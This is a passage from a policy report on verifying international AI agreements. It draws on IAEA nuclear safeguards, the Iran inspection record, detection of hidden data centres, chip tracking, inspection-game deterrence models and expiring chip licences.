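The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its comprehensive one. About 140 states now have one in force, and they report on uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same nuclear site. But they may not do this "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits cannot replace regular inspections.

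Inspectors also began to take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. The result shows that someone handled uranium enriched to that level, but not how much, or necessarily where. In 2003, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Two years later, the IAEA attributed most of them to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

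The agency replaced uniform rules with the state-level approaches described earlier, which start by identifying every technically plausible path to a weapon. Analysts can estimate how long each step would take and how much material it would need. They can also calculate the chance of detecting a step that uses declared material. But inspectors have no list of secret plants to sample from, so analysts have to use judgement to estimate the chance of detecting one.

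Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret plant, and that their search would find an existing plant with probability $p$. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the plant exists falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)}{1-0.1\,p}.$$

With $p = 50\%$ it falls to about 5%, but with $p = 10\%$ only to about 9%. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if it would probably have found a site had there been one. The IAEA publishes neither number, and it is hard to see how the agency could measure them. The strength of its broader conclusion, that it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, depends on how likely its search was to find any.

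The record suggests that the IAEA depends heavily on outside help to find undeclared facilities. Baker counts four states where it investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA had special powers from the Security Council. Its own routine work didn't start any of the four investigations. But almost all of these cases involve states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are weak evidence about the reformed system.

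Once an investigation has begun, the agency's analysts can be very effective. For example, Syria said it had bought certain material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

### Iran since 2021

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA access beyond ordinary safeguards, including to the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran ended this access in February 2021, when it also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and its Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the agency had installed under the deal. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they couldn't tell how many more it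 had built in the meantime.

Inspectors had access to the enriched uranium until Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attack nine days later. The table shows the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, as of 13 June. The last two columns are calculated as if all the uranium in each group were enriched to that group's upper limit.

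| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% uranium. The agency estimated the other 8 kg, about a fifth of a significant quantity, from Iran's information and earlier operating records. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this didn't mean Iran had one (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026).

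Inspectors should check this material every month. By the agency's report of 13 November 2026, at least 17 months had passed since the last check, so the next one was at least 16 months overdue. The conversion time for such compounds is one to three weeks, but Iran would probably want to enrich its uranium further first. Nobody outside the country knows whether it has working centrifuges to do so.

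Access nearly resumed in September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an inspection agreement in Cairo. Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Between then and June, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, even though the 2025 attacks had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched.

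Satellite images have not made up for the lost access. In February 2026, the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. In June, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site. That would be nearly five significant quantities and would leave almost six unaccounted for.

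Isfahan also has a declared enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. They had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In its November report, the agency stated that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any. Iran argues that it cannot resume normal inspections while the United States threatens to attack again, and The Business Times reports that Grossi has proposed "gradual measures" instead. In the latest exchange, on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

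If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium they find. But the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it, so Iran would have an innocent explanation for any shortfall, and the agency might never be able to disprove it.

A similar gap at a data centre would do more damage. In 17 months, 100,000 H100s deliver about 52 million chip-days, enough for 179 training runs of $10^{25}$ operations. Even one month would be enough for ten. On their return, inspectors might find every chip in its rack, but without trustworthy records they couldn't tell what the chips had computed. Inspectors already have this problem with Iran's centrifuges, whose production they can no longer reconstruct.

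### How large a data centre could a state hide?

A secret data centre leaves no particles for inspectors to collect from surfaces, and from outside it looks like any other data centre. But it uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

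How easily an undeclared site can be detected depends on its size. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site of this size. They expect a site with 100,000 H100s, which would need about 120 megawatts at the same rate, to be detectable. They don't say where between these sizes detection becomes likely.

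A 6-megawatt cluster would give off about as much heat as midday sunlight delivers to a roof measuring 100 by 60 metres. An infrared camera would have a better chance of detecting this heat on a winter night, but the state could put the chips in a factory that is warm anyway or cool them with river water. The electricity supply might not reveal the site either. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, any of which could hold such a cluster among its ordinary servers. They also point out that a single naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more without a grid connection.

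A site of 5,000 chips is large enough to matter. At the rate used in this report, it would complete $10^{25}$ operations in 58 days. It is also more than 300 times the size of the largest cluster that the institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

The problem also gets worse over time. Scher and Thiergart use estimates that each year chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt and algorithms need a third as much computation for the same result. Together, these trends cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 6 megawatts today would need 1.25 megawatts after one year and 0.26 after two, if the state could get new chips.

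### Spreading the chips over many sites

For a larger project, a state could link several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which together have as many chips as the detectable site of 100,000. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they argue that a government could easily afford a 30% higher cost. If this means 30% more chip-days, the 20 sites would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 38 days instead of 29.

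However, every additional site is another chance for discovery. If each of the 20 had an independent 10% chance of being found, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

With a 2% chance per site, it would be 33%. Dispersal therefore helps a state only if small sites are far harder to find than large ones. Nobody seems to have tested how well analysts can find a data centre that a government is trying to hide, so the best evidence is Scher and Thiergart's judgement.

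Looking for small sites also produces more false leads. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3,000 buildings in a country use about as much power as a 5,000-chip cluster, and that 20 of them contain a hidden cluster of that size. A screening method that flags 90% of the hidden clusters and 5% of the other buildings would produce 18 correct leads and 149 false ones. Inspectors would then need the right to enter 167 buildings, some of which would belong to the armed forces.

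Other sources could shorten that list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Scher and colleagues would interview the people who build and run them, including the technicians who install the cooling. Local residents may also notice something. A site of 5,000 chips needs fewer suppliers and employees than one of 100,000, but splitting 100,000 chips across 20 smaller sites probably requires more in total.

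However, tips can expose inspectors to accusations of spying. In November 2026, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could turn IAEA inspectors into American spies, and Grossi had to promise that the inspectors would protect confidential information. A chip inspectorate would need intelligence from the United States or China to find secret sites in the other country, and would face the same accusation whenever it acted on a tip.

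### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips is more effective than looking for buildings. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched for data centres would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips. Advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories. If inspectors registered every chip there and tracked it until it was destroyed, a state would have no advanced chips to put in a secret data centre.

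Baker's 2023 report describes how this could work using methods adapted from nuclear arms control. He presents it as evidence that a reliable system is possible, not as a recommendation.

| How a state could get hidden chips | Checks that Baker describes |
|---|---|
| A declared factory makes more than it reports | Instruments on the machines, purchase records for materials, monitoring of everything that leaves |
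| A declared factory contains secret machines | Searches for machines and hidden rooms, purchase records |
| The state builds a secret factory | Satellites, sales records of equipment suppliers, inspections of suspect sites |
| Chips leave a declared data centre or store | Random checks of chip identities, cameras |
| Chips disappear in transit | Cameras throughout the journey, random checks at the destination |
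| The state falsely reports chips as destroyed | Inspectors at the destruction, or storage until the chips are obsolete |

A second group of checks would look for the chips wherever the state used them, using satellites, records of data-centre equipment, inspections of suspect sites and searches of declared data centres for extra chips. Informants could help at every stage. In total, Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering.

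The advantage of several layers is easy to calculate. If each of five independent layers has only a 40% chance of detecting a violation, together they have a chance of

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that controls the factory, the customs service and the police can interfere with several at once. The calculation also requires the state's chips to pass through all five layers. If a chip left the factory before the system began, only the checks on where the state uses it can detect it. If there are two such layers, each with a 40% chance of detection, the combined chance is 64%.

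Baker estimates that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's or roughly the same, where "roughly the same" means less than ten times as much. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. Visiting 1,000 sites three times a year would about match the IAEA's total. But visiting them every ten days, the interval derived earlier for catching further training, would take 36,500 visits a year, more than 12 times that total. His estimate therefore fits an agreement on very large training runs better than one that also covers smaller ones.

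### What factory and customs records miss

Factories keep detailed records, but inspectors would still have some uncertainty about how many working chips were made. Chipmakers discard many chips as defective, and a state could pass off working ones as scrap. In a made-up example, if a country's factories produced enough silicon for 5 million chips a year and inspectors knew the share that worked only to within one percentage point, inspectors could miss 50,000 working chips a year.

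A factory's records may also name the wrong customer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, which US rules barred it from supplying. The orders had come through another firm, so TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not who would use them.

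Investigators can use customs data to look for shipments that vanish on the way, by comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. But a server with eight H100s weighs only about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips fit into two large cargo planes. Customs categories also tend to group AI servers with other computers, and a smuggler can give a false description. These records are therefore more useful for following up a suspicion than for calculating how many chips a country has.

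### The starting inventory

An agreement would begin with each state declaring the chips it already has. North Korea's first nuclear declaration was false, and the agency discovered this because the age of plutonium can be measured. Chips allow no equivalent test. A serial number can show a chip's manufacture date, but only if an inspector sees the chip.

South Africa is a more encouraging precedent. After joining the NPT in 1991, it gave the IAEA the operating records of its enrichment plant, and the agency took about two years to conclude that the declared stock was consistent with past production. But South Africa had already dismantled its weapons and wanted the agency to believe it. Its records also covered only a few government-controlled plants, whereas chips have passed through thousands of companies, many of which resold them.

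Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error in counting it would amount to about 150,000. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

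Chinese manufacturing adds uncertainty. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, roughly 100,000 more than the official's maximum. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's peak speed.

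The table compares these uncertainties with the 9,600 H100s that could complete $10^{25}$ operations in a month. It treats smuggled chips as H100s.

| Source of uncertainty | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the world's stock | 150,000 | 16 |
| Smuggling into China in 2024, gap between lowest and central estimates | 130,000 | 14 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, gap between the two statements | 80,000 | 8 |

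Any one of these gaps could hide several training runs of this size, so inspectors could not rule out a large hidden stock on the first day of an agreement. They could reduce the gaps by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the declarations and asking each buyer what happened to missing chips. Scher and colleagues would also monitor the black market to make sure state projects aren't buying from it. Location checks cannot help with chips that owners never register. Scher and Thiergart suggest using measures such as tax incentives to encourage owners of small numbers of chips to move them into large data centres before any agreement exists, so that fewer chips would be scattered when counting began.

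Under an agreement meant to prevent a fixed capability, a hidden stock of chips could become more dangerous over time, even as the chips wore out. Suppose a state hides 150,000 H100s and 10% fail every year. After two years, about 121,000 would still work. If algorithms improved threefold a year, those chips could do what would take 1.1 million H100s today.

Uncertainty about the starting inventory also affects how closely inspectors should watch the declared chips. If a state might already have 100,000 hidden chips, spending heavily to detect the loss of 1,000 from its declared data centres gains little at first, because the state has no need to take them. Until inspectors have narrowed their estimate of the hidden stock, an extra investigator tracing old sales may be more useful than an extra inspector counting racks.

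## From detection to response and deterrence

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre can report it, but they can't switch it off or punish its owner. INFCIRC/153 relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments, and that risk matters to a government only if it expects to lose something once it is caught. The lower the chance of detection, the larger that loss has to be.

### The simplest inspection game

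Suppose a state gains $G$ if it cheats unseen and loses $L$ if inspectors catch it in time. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. With a detection probability of $p$, cheating brings the state $(1-p)G - pL$ on average. This is negative, and the state does better to comply, when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition in terms of the chance that inspectors miss the violation. The table applies it to the IAEA's three verification levels, and the last column uses an invented gain of $9 billion.

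| Detection probability | The loss $L$ must exceed | If cheating is worth $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $G/9$ | $1 billion |
| 50% | $G$ | $9 billion |
| 20% | $4G$ | $36 billion |

An agreement can therefore rely on many inspections and a modest penalty, or on few inspections and a severe one. But inspectors control only $p$. Other governments determine $L$, and $G$ depends on what the cheating state hopes to achieve. This is why the IAEA can plan for a detection probability and still call its deterrent effect non-quantifiable. The foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) draws the same distinction between finding the best timing of inspections, which requires only technical quantities, and assessing deterrence, which also requires political ones.

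Mathematicians have studied inspection games since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the state to comply.

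False alarms make deterrence harder. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability $\alpha$, and the state loses $f$ from each false accusation, its expected loss from complying is $\alpha f$. The state then complies only if $p$ exceeds $(G + \alpha f)/(G+L)$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 90%, as in the earlier example of 230 chip tests. If $G$ and $L$ are equal and the state loses a fifth as much from a false accusation as from a true one, the required detection probability rises from 50% to 59%.

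False alarms also harm the inspectorate, which creates a second problem. If the state always complied, an inspectorate that was free to skip inspections would have a reason to skip them, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the state can be expected to cheat occasionally in this situation. It complies if the inspectorate commits to a plan in advance and the state believes the commitment. A chip agreement would therefore do well to commit publicly to its detection probabilities while keeping the dates of surprise visits secret.

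### When time matters

In the simplest game, the state is either caught or not. For a state that runs a model on stolen chips, it also matters how long it can continue before it is caught. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) assumes that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between the violation and its detection. Avenhaus describes a related model that he and Morton Canty published as *Playing for time* (2005). Inspectors carry out a less reliable inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end, which finds any violation with certainty. The state gains $G$ if it cheats all year and proportionally less if inspectors stop it sooner, but it loses $L$ either way.

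Without the earlier inspection, $L$ has to exceed $G$. A perfectly reliable inspection halfway through the year limits the state to six months of cheating, so $L$ has to exceed only $G/2$. If the inspection misses a violation with probability $\beta$, the best time for it is a fraction $(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)$ of the way through the year, and $L$ has to exceed $G/(2-\beta)$. With $\beta = 50\%$, the inspection should come after four months, and $L$ has to exceed two thirds of $G$. The inspection comes before midyear because a state that starts cheating in January has a 50% chance of being missed and continuing until December.

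These figures assume that the state sees the inspectors leave and can start cheating afterwards. If the state can't tell when the inspection happens, and the inspectorate randomizes the timing optimally, a perfectly reliable inspection lowers the required penalty to $G/e$, about 37% of $G$. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unobservable inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. A power sensor that someone reads at a time unknown to the state could therefore deter more than a visit of equal reliability, provided the state hasn't tampered with the sensor.

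Training a model is different, because the state wants a finished product. For such cases, *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduces a "critical time", the longest period within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the agreement's objectives. The $p$ in the inequality is then the chance of detection within that time. Twelve random inspections a year have a 28% chance of falling within a ten-day window, so $L$ must exceed about $2.6G$. Twelve inspections on a fixed monthly schedule leave $p$ at zero, and no value of $L$ deters the state because it never incurs it.

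A state may still face a penalty if inspectors find the violation too late. Call this penalty $M$, and suppose that they always find it eventually. The state is deterred if

$$pL + (1-p)M > (1-p)G.$$

When $p$ is zero, the punishment $M$ has to exceed $G$, the gain from a finished weapon or model. Punishing a state is usually harder once it has the weapon or model. A government with a nuclear weapon can threaten those who want to punish it, and one with a trained model can hide copies of the weights before anyone confiscates its chips.

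### Gains that no penalty matches

To deter cheating that is worth ten times the penalty, inspectors need a 91% chance of detecting it. They need 99% if it is worth a hundred times the penalty, and 99.9% if it is worth a thousand times. Sampling enough chips is easy. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are affected, about 690 checks give a 99.9% chance of picking at least one of them, which is three times as many checks as for 90%. But nobody could show that a skilled attacker would evade the inspectors' methods less than once in a thousand attempts.

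Some people expect advanced AI to bring a lasting military or economic advantage over every other country. A government that believed this might not be deterred by any penalty, even if it doubted its project would succeed. If it valued that advantage at a thousand times the penalty and gave the project a 1% chance of success, its expected gain would still be ten times the penalty. Deterrence therefore depends as much on governments' beliefs about AI as on inspections, and those beliefs could differ widely for years before anyone found out who was right.

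Fear has a similar effect. If a government suspects that its rival is secretly training a better model, complying leaves it worse off by an expected amount $C$, and $p$ has to exceed $(G+C)/(G+L)$ to deter it from cheating. Once $C$ is larger than $L$, even certain detection would not deter it. Inspections of the rival reduce $C$, so a country's willingness to comply may depend on how well inspectors can monitor its rival.

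### Iklé's question and Wohlstetter's warning

A Munich commuter who faces a €3 fare and a €60 fine (both amounts invented) should buy a ticket if inspectors check more than one passenger in twenty. Avenhaus introduces the subject with a game of this kind. The threat of a fine works here because the transport authority sets the amount beforehand and collects it on the spot. Governments can seldom set penalties for one another in advance or collect them so directly.

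Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he posed the question "After Detection—What?" in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* article. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé thought that a violator could try to discourage, evade or simply absorb the response. He expected economic sanctions to be hard to sustain, because the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies. He had little faith in world opinion, partly because people forget quickly.

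Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response only brings back the situation before the agreement, so the violator risks nothing by trying. Iklé summarised this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inequality, $L$ is then zero, so even a detection probability of 99% is too low. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before, but the countries that impose it must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

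Roberts found that governments had built many institutions for handling violations since 1961, and he considered Iklé's pessimism partly out of date. He reported, for example, that the US negotiator Robert Gallucci credited the threat of sanctions with helping to change North Korea's course in the 1990s. But Roberts also saw that as agreements came to include more countries, many members had little reason to punish a violation that didn't threaten them. East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq, and Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea.

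Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, argued in his 1976–77 essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" that a state could lawfully separate and store plutonium until it was only a short step from a bomb. Inspectors might detect that last step at once, but the warning would come too late for other governments to act on it.

The same argument applies to a state that lawfully owns 100,000 linked chips, employs experienced engineers and already has a strong model. It could finish further training within days of first breaking a rule. Negotiators can gain more time by limiting what states may lawfully hold, for instance by capping cluster size, than by asking inspectors to report faster. But such limits also restrict countries that never intended to cheat.

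### Iran, 2002 to 2006

Iran's case shows how long governments can take to respond. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | The opposition group names the sites | 0 |
| 21 February 2003 | The IAEA's director general visits Natanz | 191 |
| 6 June 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran failed to meet its safeguards obligations | 296 |
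| 24 September 2005 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance | 1,137 |
| 4 February 2006 | The board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 1,270 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,592 |

The referral took 1,270 days, or almost three and a half years. That is more than 120 times the 7–10 days that the IAEA estimates it takes to convert plutonium metal, and about three and a half times its longest conversion time, one year for low-enriched uranium. The last step alone, from the finding of non-compliance to the referral, took 133 days. Cochran had warned a few months earlier that the detection windows left too little time for diplomacy.

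The comparison is somewhat unfair to the governments. They had not found that a significant quantity was missing, and they didn't think Iran was days away from a bomb. Britain, France and Germany used the threat of referral to negotiate, and Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for part of the period. So the delay shows how slowly governments act when they believe they have time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board can refer a case to the UN Security Council within weeks. It referred North Korea in 1993, about five weeks after backing a special inspection there, and again in 2003, six weeks after North Korea expelled the inspectors. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

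For chips, even six weeks is long. A state that moved 10,000 H100s to a secret site would need five to seven weeks to train a new model with $10^{25}$ operations. If inspectors noticed the loss after ten days and needed five more to confirm it, other governments would have 20 to 34 days to interrupt the training. If the response took as long as the Iranian referral, the state could complete about 44 such runs on the same chips. If it only wanted to train an existing model further, it might finish before inspectors confirmed the loss.

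### What governments could do about stolen or altered chips

**Halting supply and servicing.** The countries that make advanced chips could stop supplying new chips, spare parts and software updates. This would hardly affect a short project. If 5% of chips need service each year, a state running 10,000 chips for 29 days would lose about 40. Over several years the harm would be much greater, because the state would also miss every new generation of chips. The threat is strongest against countries that import all their chips. China makes some of its own and has no comparable hold over the United States, so in an agreement between the two, this penalty would work mostly against China.

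**Sanctions.** Broader sanctions can cost a state far more than the chips are worth, but they take time to agree on. The United States and China can both veto them in the UN Security Council, so the Council is nearly useless against either. Negotiators could reduce the delay by settling the penalties in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback" rule under which UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and agreeing on penalties in advance cannot prevent such refusals.

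**Resumed competition.** The other side could declare the agreement void and start its own large training runs. It needs nobody's permission, so the threat is credible if it has kept its chips and staff ready. But a response that only returns both countries to their earlier race is restorative in Iklé's sense, and the violator keeps its head start. The threat is a much stronger deterrent to a country that expects to lose an open race than to one that expects to win.

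### Licences that expire

All these responses require someone to decide to act. With licences that expire, the decision works the other way round: the chips stop unless someone decides to let them continue. One possible design works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a counter into each chip, together with a key for checking the licensing authority's signature.
2. The authority signs a licence that names one chip, allows it a certain amount of work and carries a serial number.
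3. The chip checks the signature, refuses any serial number it has already used, and adds the permitted work to its counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip computes. At zero, the chip slows down or stops.
5. The authority signs the next licence only if the state has passed its inspections.

Measuring a chip's allowance in work instead of days avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, which a state might try to slow down. But an idle chip keeps its unused allowance, so the authority has to limit how much a state can save up.

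The length of the licence determines how much a state can still do after it is caught. If the authority renews the licences of 100,000 H100s all at once, and inspectors discover a violation just afterwards, the remaining computation is:

| Licence covers | Chip-days left | Training runs of $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of work | 3 million | 10 |
| 7 days of work | 700,000 | 2.4 |
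| 1 day of work | 100,000 | 0.35 |

Licences would have to cover less than three days to prevent even one such run, and less than an hour and a half to prevent further training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1.

Such short licences would worry honest owners because a network failure or political quarrel could shut down everything that runs on the chips, including hospitals and banks. Governments would also argue about who signs. If a licence needs signatures from both the United States and China, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign, but if either signature is enough, a violator can license itself. A neutral authority would avoid both problems, but both governments would have to trust it with the power to shut down their data centres, which neither would give the other.

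Expiring licences help only while the chip's protection holds. A state that has disabled the licence check doesn't need a renewal, and one that has stolen the authority's signing key can issue its own licences. Expiry therefore works best against chips that a state has moved but not altered, especially if renewal also requires a location check. If the state has altered 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, withholding licences will stop the other 90,000. This penalty raises $L$, but the forbidden training continues on the altered chips. A patient government could also develop its attack on a few samples, comply for years, and use the method on the whole stock when the authority first refuses a renewal. The licences would then delay it only by as long as it takes to unlock the chips.

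### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that governments will choose the required detection probability politically, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as something one can calculate. Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but it was the governments that set these numbers, by deciding how much uncertainty they could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

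Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To verify that a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. From these they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers and which sites serve its armed forces. Better analysis would extract more secrets from the same data, so the inspected country would restrict what it hands over. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitoring system can make an agreement less likely.

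An inspected state gives up secrets whether it complies or cheats, so this loss cancels out of the inequality and doesn't change which of the two the state prefers. It does affect whether the state signs the agreement at all, a choice that the simplest inspection game leaves out.

One reply is that technical work changes the options governments choose between. Suppose, with invented figures, that instruments record 50 suspicious events a year, one of which is a secret test. Three inspections, the Soviet number, have a 6% chance of picking the test, and seven, the American number, have a 14% chance. By the inequality, the penalty has to exceed about $16G$ or $6G$, so neither offer deters much. If better instruments can dismiss 40 of the events as earthquakes, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, and three inspections become more likely to find the test than seven were before. This requires no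 extra visits and reveals little about military sites. For chips, a trusted cluster that reports only "pass" or "fail" might similarly raise the detection probability without exposing a model's weights.

Daley accepts part of this. He says technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, and he wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what left the building. He cites a method that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown it would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The reply therefore makes a convincing case for research but is much weaker as a prediction about governments. Daley's historical example also supports the reply in one respect, because an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part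 of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of joint tests before negotiators commit to positions.

He also writes that inspectors who find a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

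The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability for which countries compete through chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to the idea that a cap on chips would limit everything a country can do with AI. It is less persuasive against counting chips, which are physical goods.

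### The US-China talks of late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence". Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions verification.

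In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and to share good practice in testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not mention inspections or chip counts in the reported remarks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

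An incident channel could still help a later inspectorate, which would need a quick way to ask about a broken seal or a chip that had stopped responding. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Setting that threshold would raise some of the same questions as defining a significant quantity, but the two governments would be relying on each other's reports, with no inspectors to check them.
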